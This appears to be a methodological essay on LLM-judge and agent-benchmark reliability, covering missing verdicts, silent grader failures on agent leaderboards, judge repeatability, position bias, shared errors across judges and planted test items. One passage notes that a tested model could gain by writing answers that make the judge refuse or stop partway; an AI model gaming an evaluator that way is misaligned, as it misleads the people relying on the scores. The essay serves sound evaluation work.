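Suppose model A's answers leave the judge without a readable verdict far more often than model B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing verdicts | 24% | 4% |
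| Favourable share of the rest | 60% | 56% |
| Score, missing counted as wrong | 45.6% | 53.8% |
| Score, half credit | 57.6% | 55.8% |
| Score, missing excluded | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| Lowest and highest possible score | 45.6% to 69.6% | 53.8% to 57.8% |

Model B wins if missing verdicts count as wrong, and model A wins under the other two conventions. If the same share of each model's missing verdicts would have been favourable, A is ahead when that share exceeds about 41%. We can't tell from the readable verdicts whether it does. When two models' score ranges don't overlap, their order is the same under every convention.

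In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Llama-3.1-70B judge marks each answer to 3,772 questions about drugs as Yes, Partial (worth half) or No. It gave no readable verdict on 47% of the answers from DrugClaw-graph, one version of the researchers' own system, and on 30% from another version, DrugClaw-linear. It almost always gave a readable verdict for the competing systems. The main results exclude missing verdicts, and an appendix counts them as No. The overall index gives 40% of its weight to the judge's score and 60% to citation quality, so readers can calculate the change in the judge's score from the change in the index.

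| System | Index, missing excluded | Index, missing as No | Judge's score, missing excluded | Judge's score, missing as No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw-graph | 0.632 | 0.504 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| DrugClaw-linear | 0.626 | 0.548 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 with no tools | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DeepEvidence | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

DrugClaw-graph falls from first to third on the index, and DrugClaw-linear moves up to first, so Wang and colleagues are right that one of their systems leads either way. On the judge's score alone, though, DrugClaw-linear's 20-point lead over DeepEvidence becomes a tie.

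Their figures on refusals suggest that No is the more accurate score for most of these missing verdicts. The judge's instructions accept a refusal only when the reference answer also reports no data. ToolUniverse, another competing system, refused 88% of the questions, and the judge accepted at most 5% of those refusals. At most about 620 questions could therefore have a no-data reference, even if every question ToolUniverse answered had one. DrugClaw-graph refused about 1,820 questions, so at least 1,200 of its refusals were wrong. The judge accepted 97% of the refusals on which it gave a readable verdict, so nearly all the wrong ones must be among the roughly 1,770 answers with no verdict. If the judge applied its instructions consistently, at least two-thirds of the missing verdicts should have been No, and DrugClaw-graph's score from the judge would be at most 0.52 instead of 0.69.

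### An agent that was graded half the time

A verdict can also be missing because the grader never ran. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found such cases on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents. The graders in these cases were programs that check a database, not model judges, but the leaderboard still had to score the ungraded episodes.

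In the TAU-bench Airline benchmark, an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models in two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The Tool-Calling scaffold was written for this benchmark, and the Generalist scaffold was written for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised work.

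TAU-bench grades an episode only when the agent calls a tool that ends it or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist usually finished its work, sent the customer a closing message and exited. If it had transferred the customer to a human, the transfer triggered the grader. Otherwise the customer rarely sent the stop signal, so most of these episodes went ungraded and HAL stored them as failures. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 51% of Generalist's.

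Liu could tell which episodes had been graded because the grader replays the reference solution in the agent's environment and leaves those actions in the agent's record. Liu then replayed the agents' actions from the ungraded episodes and applied the benchmark's rule, without rerunning any model. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and Tool-Calling's barely changed, so the two agents, previously 13 points apart, tied.

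Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. The rule passes those whenever the database is unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's score still rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and each of the 23 newly passed episodes contained the required change. The evidence is weaker for individual models because each comparison uses only one or two runs. Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, and the order reversed only with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

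HAL's case is unusual because the missing grades could be recovered, so each convention can be checked against the actual score. Counting the missing grades as wrong gave 0.30. Assuming that the 51% of episodes graded also holds for these 41 tasks, excluding the ungraded episodes would have given about 0.59, and half credit about 0.55. The score after grading was 0.43, so all three were off by more than 10 points. Only about a quarter of the ungraded episodes passed, compared with well over half of the graded ones.

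### A re-grade that failed without an error

Re-grading old records can create new errors. Liu also re-graded saved conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, with the benchmark's own command. Some telecom tasks were recorded in a "solo" mode, which the command identifies by matching one agent name. Four files used a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt their environments without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to those tools returned "not found", and the program printed warnings but continued. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the recognised name kept its original score, which isolates the name check as the cause.

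When the command failed to rebuild the environment, it counted that as a failure by the agent, so it never reported a missing verdict. Liu recommends that the command stop when too many replayed calls return results that differ from the originals.

Correcting a grader can also change a ranking. An announced fix to τ²-bench's banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for the airline tasks flipped 77 of 800 results, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

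Liu reported the problems on 3 September 2026, along with a cost column that counted some HAL calls twice. On 7 October a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three HAL errors, including the appearance of the grader's actions in the agents' records. The leaderboard now describes Generalist's airline scores as lower bounds that aren't directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. The archived scores are unchanged. By 3 November the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied, and a volunteer's fix for the name check was still waiting for approval.

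Liu mainly recommends printing the graded share beside each score. Readers who saw "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have known immediately that nearly half the verdicts were missing, and they could have calculated the bounds from those two numbers.

### Whose failure it is

There is a reasonable case for marking down a tested model that doesn't follow a required format, since it was given the instruction and software that depends on the format would fail in the same way. The case is strongest when the output is the work itself. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the agent SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of 500 tasks, compared with 4 for its rival Agentless. Masters and colleagues calculate that Agentless led by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 if they are excluded. Someone who wanted those 50 issues fixed would have got nothing from SWE-agent,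 so 15.6 seems the better figure.

The case for giving zero is weaker when the format is only a convenience for the evaluator. A medical knowledge benchmark that gives zero for a missing tag partly tests whether the model writes tags, and a low token limit can cause a missing tag regardless of what the model knows. Reporting format compliance and accuracy separately lets readers decide how much the format matters. The evaluator still needs a rule for how answers that remain unreadable affect the accuracy figure.

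A judge's failure to give a verdict doesn't justify marking down the tested model, because a zero would record the judge's failure as the tested model's. The tested model did not receive the judge's instructions, did not set the judge's token limit, and can't make the judge write a verdict line.

Some answers may themselves cause the judge to fail. Wang and colleagues blame DrugClaw-graph's long, many-part answers, and a second judge, gpt-oss-120b, failed on half of them too, which suggests the answers contributed. But an answer that is hard to judge isn't necessarily wrong. Excluding such answers is no safer than marking them wrong, because a model could then gain from writing text that makes the judge refuse or stop partway. The evaluator should send them to another judge or to a person, and report the bounds for any that still have no verdict.

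Counting a missing verdict as "wrong" doesn't always penalize the tested model. If a judge labels answers as harmful or safe and the software stores a 0 for any verdict it can't read, that 0 may mean "not harmful", in which case every parsing failure makes the model look safer.

A judge should lose credit for an unreadable verdict only when the judge is the model being tested. *SLMJury* tests judges, so it records an unreadable verdict as a failure to follow instructions and never as a correct judgement.

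## What agreement checks can and cannot detect

Missing verdicts leave gaps in the data that evaluators can count, but misread and mistaken verdicts don't. To avoid paying for human labels, evaluators often compare machine labels with each other and treat high agreement as a sign of accuracy. But an agreement rate only measures how often the labels match, so it can't reveal a mistake that all of them share.

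The main checks expose different errors:

| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers label the same opinion | Misreadings by one reader | Misreadings by both, and every mistake the judge makes |
| One judge runs several times | Verdicts that change by chance | Mistakes and biases that the judge repeats |
| Several judges assess the same answer | Mistakes peculiar to one judge | Mistakes the judges share, and faults in a prompt or parser they all use |
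| Overall verdict against criterion scores | Verdicts that contradict the judge's own scores | A wrong impression that affects every score |
| Planted items with known answers | Failures on cases like the planted ones | Failures on cases nobody thought to plant |

### Two readers of the same verdict

If two readers each misread 2% of binary verdicts and their errors are independent, both will misread the same verdict 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time. Exactly one will misread it 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92% of the time. In 10,000 verdicts, that is 392 disagreements and 4 shared errors that an agreement check would miss. Having a person settle every disagreement would therefore remove nearly all the misreadings.

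If both readers follow the same faulty rule, they misread the same 2% of verdicts. They never disagree, so no verdict goes to a person and 200 errors stay in the data.

For binary labels, let *d* be the share of verdicts on which the readers disagree and *s* the share that both misread. Exactly one reader is wrong in each disagreement, so

average error rate = s + d/2

The evaluator can observe *d* but not *s*. If the disagreement rate is 3.92%, the readers' average error rate is at least 1.96%, but the error rate could be high however low the disagreement rate is.

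Two readers are more likely to make independent errors when they work differently, as a regular expression and a language model do. Two parsers copied from the same codebase can share a bug. Aamir and Bin Adil detected their parser's fault from an impossible distribution of labels. A second copy of the parser would have agreed perfectly with the first. Different models can also default to the same answer, as Cichoń and Dmitruk's readers did on texts with no verdict line.

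### Running the same judge again

Evaluators often set a judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero and assume its verdicts will then repeat. Ayyagari tested this assumption in the main study that followed the pilot. Four judges each assessed stored answers from ten models ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The flip rate is the share of run pairs that give different verdicts on the same comparison. For MT-Bench, where judges score single answers from 1 to 10, it measures how often the higher-scoring of two models changes, including changes to or from a tie.

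| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Flip rate, MT-Bench (first turn) | Mean MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |

Since structured output made almost every verdict readable, these changes should come from the judges and not from the parser.

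The flips were concentrated on a minority of comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict in all its runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. This disagreement rate was between 34% and 40% for every judge on both pairwise benchmarks, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons they judged inconsistently.

Most of this instability averaged out in the rankings. No model's overall win or loss against the reference changed between runs, and each judge's top model stayed the same. Gemini's top three and top five were also stable. But on Arena-Hard, the set of models in Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in 51% to 62% of pairs of runs, depending on how ties were broken, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36%, because two models were almost tied for fifth place.

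Ayyagari also estimated that six or seven of the nine neighbouring pairs in each Arena-Hard ranking, depending on the judge, were too close to separate statistically. With a perfectly repeatable judge, at least five would still have been too close, because most of the uncertainty came from having only 500 prompts. An evaluator who wants a firmer ranking therefore gains more from adding prompts than from repeating verdicts on the existing ones.

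Ayyagari did not disable caching, so the cloud service may sometimes have returned a stored reply. The true flip rates could be higher, and caching could explain part of Haiku's consistency. All four judges also ran on one platform.

Repeated runs are a poor test of a parser. Aamir and Bin Adil's substring bug caused the program to store both CORRECT and INCORRECT as CORRECT, so a judge that alternated between the two would have looked perfectly stable.

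### How many repeats a stable verdict takes

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how many runs it takes to get a stable verdict. Two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's runs differed from its majority verdict. Yagubyan then drew smaller sets of runs and checked how often their majority verdict matched the one from all 50.

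| Questions | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Easy (fewer than 10% of runs dissent) | 1 | 3 |
| Hard (at least 10% dissent) | 15 | More than 50 |

These numbers probably don't apply at temperature zero, where the dissenting share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan still recommends at least ten runs at that setting. The study also randomised the order of the answers between runs, so some of the apparent randomness may be position bias.

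Agreement is measured against the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. If a judge prefers the worse answer in 70% of its runs, a majority vote of eleven runs will choose the worse answer about 92% of the time, so repetition makes that judge more consistent but less accurate.

### Stable verdicts with a bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for judges that were both stable and biased. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. For 16 of the judges, they measured agreement between repeated runs and position bias. They define position bias as how far the first answer's win rate is from 50% when every pair appears in both orders.

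Two of the 16 judges were highly repeatable but strongly biased. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability score of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, and a position bias of 19.2 percentage points, the largest in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 with a bias of 12.5 points. An evaluator who only repeated the runs would have rated both as excellent.

Ayyagari's main study also couldn't detect position bias, because it always showed the reference answer first. The pilot swapped the order and found the same winner both ways, but one of the two models came from a clearly stronger tier, which could hide a small position bias. Comparing the two studies also shows that a more repeatable judge can have more position bias. Haiku 4.5 was far more repeatable than Gemini 2.5 Pro in Ayyagari's runs, yet Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 4.1 points for Haiku and 0.2 for Gemini.

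Comparing a judge with human labels can mislead too, if the evaluator reports only the percentage of matches. Suppose 90% of answers are correct and a judge marks every answer correct. It matches the human labels 90% of the time without distinguishing anything. Cohen's κ corrects for such matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge in this example has a κ of zero. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded κ by 34 to 41 points for all 21 judges. The gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

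The paper attributes the gap between raw agreement and κ on MT-Bench to chance agreement, which it puts at about one third, but its own numbers suggest a second cause. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 84.9% and κ was 0.511. With chance agreement at one third, that κ implies an observed agreement of only about 67%. The raw figure probably leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while κ seems to include them. If so, about half of this judge's 34-point gap comes from dropping the ties and half from chance agreement. Either way, "85% agreement" overstates how well the judge reproduces human verdicts.

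A judge that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest κ on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, but ranked twentieth of 21 on JudgeBench, where they record objective correctness.

### Several judges

A second judge can expose errors that the first one repeats. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro beating the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge. On Arena-Hard, only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked it below. Gemini may favour its own answers, or the judges may have differed in how they treated answers that hit the study's length limit. The disagreement shows that the ranking needs checking, but not which judge is right.

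Agreement between judges is harder to interpret, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had twelve models answer a yes-or-no question about 500 financial documents and compared their answers with those of a stronger model. The median pair of models both differed from the stronger model on the same document 5.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Correcting the stronger model's known mistakes barely changed this ratio. If the errors of the two readers in the earlier example overlapped as much, the readers would share an error on 0.22% of verdicts instead of 0.04%.

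Agreement between models does not guarantee a label that people would accept. In a small comparison reported in *From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026), two models and two human readers judged whether 100 replacement quotations kept the meaning of the originals. The models agreed with each other on 86 quotations, and the humans agreed with each other on 83. On six of the 86, both humans chose a different label from the models.

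The cost of overlap grows with the size of the panel. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would be as informative as *n* votes with an average correlation of *ρ*:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent votes. *JuryProbe* (2026) cites Kohli, who found the same problem in real panels.

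Tests of panels give mixed results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median verdict of several judges and found no panel that clearly beat the best single judge on any dataset. The median of three language-model judges also repeated 82 of 83 confident errors made by Jev, a model that specialises in returning decisions. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found more support for panels. Its jury had a significantly higher rank correlation than each of ten single judges on completeness, but did not clearly beat Claude 3.7 or gpt-oss-120b on groundedness. Both studies are consistent with a panel being safer than a randomly chosen judge but little better than the best one available.

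### Verdicts that a judge's own criteria don't explain

An evaluator can also look for contradictions within a single judge's reply. If a judge scores answer A higher on every criterion and then names B the winner, either the judge or the parser has probably made a mistake.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, applied this idea to Arena-Hard. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted the overall verdict as a weighted sum of the five scores:

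overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + ... + b₅ × style + error

A more flexible version also included squares and products of the scores. The table shows how much variation in overall verdicts remained unexplained.

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | Not tested |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0% to 60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4% to 90.5% | 70.8% |

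Feuer and colleagues conclude that these judges don't follow their rubric. That is plausible for DeepSeek-R1-32B, but unexplained variation could have other sources. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so a judge that gave correctness more weight in maths than in creative writing would be following its instructions and still fit the formula badly. The pipeline also recorded "no preference" when it could not extract a verdict. If a judge clearly favoured A on every criterion but its overall verdict was unreadable, the stored tie would count as incoherence. Anyone using this check should first remove items whose verdicts could not be extracted.

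A close fit doesn't prove accuracy either. The correlation between scores exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so the judges may have formed one general impression and repeated it five times. If that impression was wrong, every score would support the wrong verdict. A parser that reversed every overall verdict would flip only the signs of the weights and leave the quality of the fit unchanged, so the evaluator needs to check those signs as well as the unexplained share.

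The unexplained variation almost disappeared when Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which summarise each model's wins and losses. They argue that the conversion hides uncertainty. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes some random error, as Ayyagari's stable rankings show, but not consistent bias.

### Four models and the same omissions

Gun's study of debt covenants shows how a shared pipeline can produce high agreement and shared errors. A covenant is a condition in a loan agreement, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Four open-weight models searched 15,600 annual reports by US companies for covenants with a numerical threshold. The models extracted facts from documents rather than judging another model's answers, but fixed rules turned their output into a yes or no for each report, much as a parser does with a judge's verdict.

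All four models gave the same label to 89% of the reports. To test those labels, Gun had two stronger models read 420 complete reports and resolved their disagreements by hand. This second reading confirmed a threshold in 138 of the 140 reports where all four original models had recorded one, and found a threshold in 16 of the 220 where all four had recorded none.

Every one of the 16 omissions came from a rule that applied to all four models, although several different rules were responsible:

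| Shared cause | Omissions |
|---|---|
| The prompt did not ask for that kind of clause as a covenant threshold | 8 |
| The program that selected passages left the clause out | 5 |
| The threshold was a formula, and the parser accepted only numbers | 2 |
| The quotation check rejected a correct answer | 1 |

In the last case, all four models found the right clause, a minimum interest-coverage ratio of 2:1. The sentence ran across a page break, and each model left the page number and header out of its quotation. The program could not find these quotations in the original text, so it discarded all four answers. MedVision's quotation check guards against invented answers, but the check in this case discarded correct ones, and comparing the models could not have revealed the error.

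Gun estimates that about 5% of the unanimous "no" labels were wrong, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 9.2%. The figure is about 1% under a narrower definition that counts only tests a borrower has to keep meeting. The readers were language models too, so errors they had in common could bias these estimates in either direction.

Gun also changed one rule without changing the models' stored output. The first version counted only thresholds in the main report, and the second also counted those in attached loan documents. The share of reports with a threshold rose by 2.6 to 3.0 points for every model, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. The new rule also altered a finding that researchers might publish, because the rise in threshold disclosure between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 was about 13 points under the first version and less than 8 under the second.

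Simple algebra explains why agreement barely moved. Each model's label combines the truth, an error that all the models share and an error of its own. The truth and the shared error are the same for models *a* and *b*, so both cancel when an evaluator compares the labels:

label of a − label of b = own error of a − own error of b

Correcting for chance doesn't help. After the rule change, κ rose for every pair of models, while Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, fell for every pair. Both changed mainly because more reports were now labeled "yes".

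### Planted items with known answers

Planted items can expose shared errors because the evaluator knows the correct result in advance. A parser's test suite uses such items, but it tests only the parser. To test the whole chain, the evaluator has to give the judge answers whose correct verdicts are already known.

Gun planted defects in 90 records that two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, were checking for accuracy. Both rejected all 90. If the true miss rate on such defects were 3.3%, a test of this size would still show no misses about 5% of the time.

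The models' perfect scores were also weak evidence of how they would judge less obvious cases. Their verdicts matched on only 86% of 700 ordinary records. Claude had accepted 60 of those records in both of its earlier runs. On a fresh reading, it accepted 57 of the 60 again, while GPT-6.2 Sol accepted 42.

A test for omissions had a similar result. Gun inserted passages from other reports into 18 sections where the original models had found nothing. Seventeen passages met the definition and one did not, and both readers, Claude and GPT-6.2 Sol, classified all 18 correctly. On 22 untouched sections, Claude flagged none and GPT-6.2 Sol flagged six, all in a catch-all category. Five of those six described standing conditions or proposed rules, which the definition excludes. Planted items should therefore include borderline cases whose answers people have already agreed on.

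### What to pay for and what to send to a person

The cheapest check is to run a second parser over the judge's stored opinions. Running the judge again multiplies the bill by the number of runs. Ayyagari's pilots cost about $33, while the full study, with four judges and ten runs of most comparisons, cost about $5,000. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for a published leaderboard, which is affordable for a company training a new model but can be expensive for someone comparing prompts. Norman and colleagues suggest at least three runs with caching disabled, both answer orders, and two benchmarks with different kinds of labels. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls.

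Several results should trigger human review:

- Two readers give the same opinion different labels.
- A verdict changes between runs or when the answers swap places.
- The overall verdict contradicts the criterion scores.
- The chain fails a planted item.
- A change to a prompt or parser moves many labels in the same direction, even if agreement stays flat.

For the last of these, Gun recommends counting the items on which two models switch labels together. That count would have shown the effect of the loan documents, which the disagreement rate did not show.

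A person also needs to read a random sample of items on which everything agrees. If two readers share an error on 2% of the verdicts they agree on, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one such error. At 5%, a sample of 59 is enough. Checking the reader takes less work than checking the judge, because the person only has to find the verdict in the opinion, not grade the answer.

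The sample should cover unanimous acceptances and unanimous rejections separately, since one may be much less reliable than the other. In Gun's sample, about 1% of the unanimous "yes" labels were wrong, compared with 7% of the unanimous "no" labels. Unanimous acceptances can also be the less reliable group. *JuryProbe* focuses on false claims that every judge accepts, and checks the acceptances it flags as risky against outside evidence.
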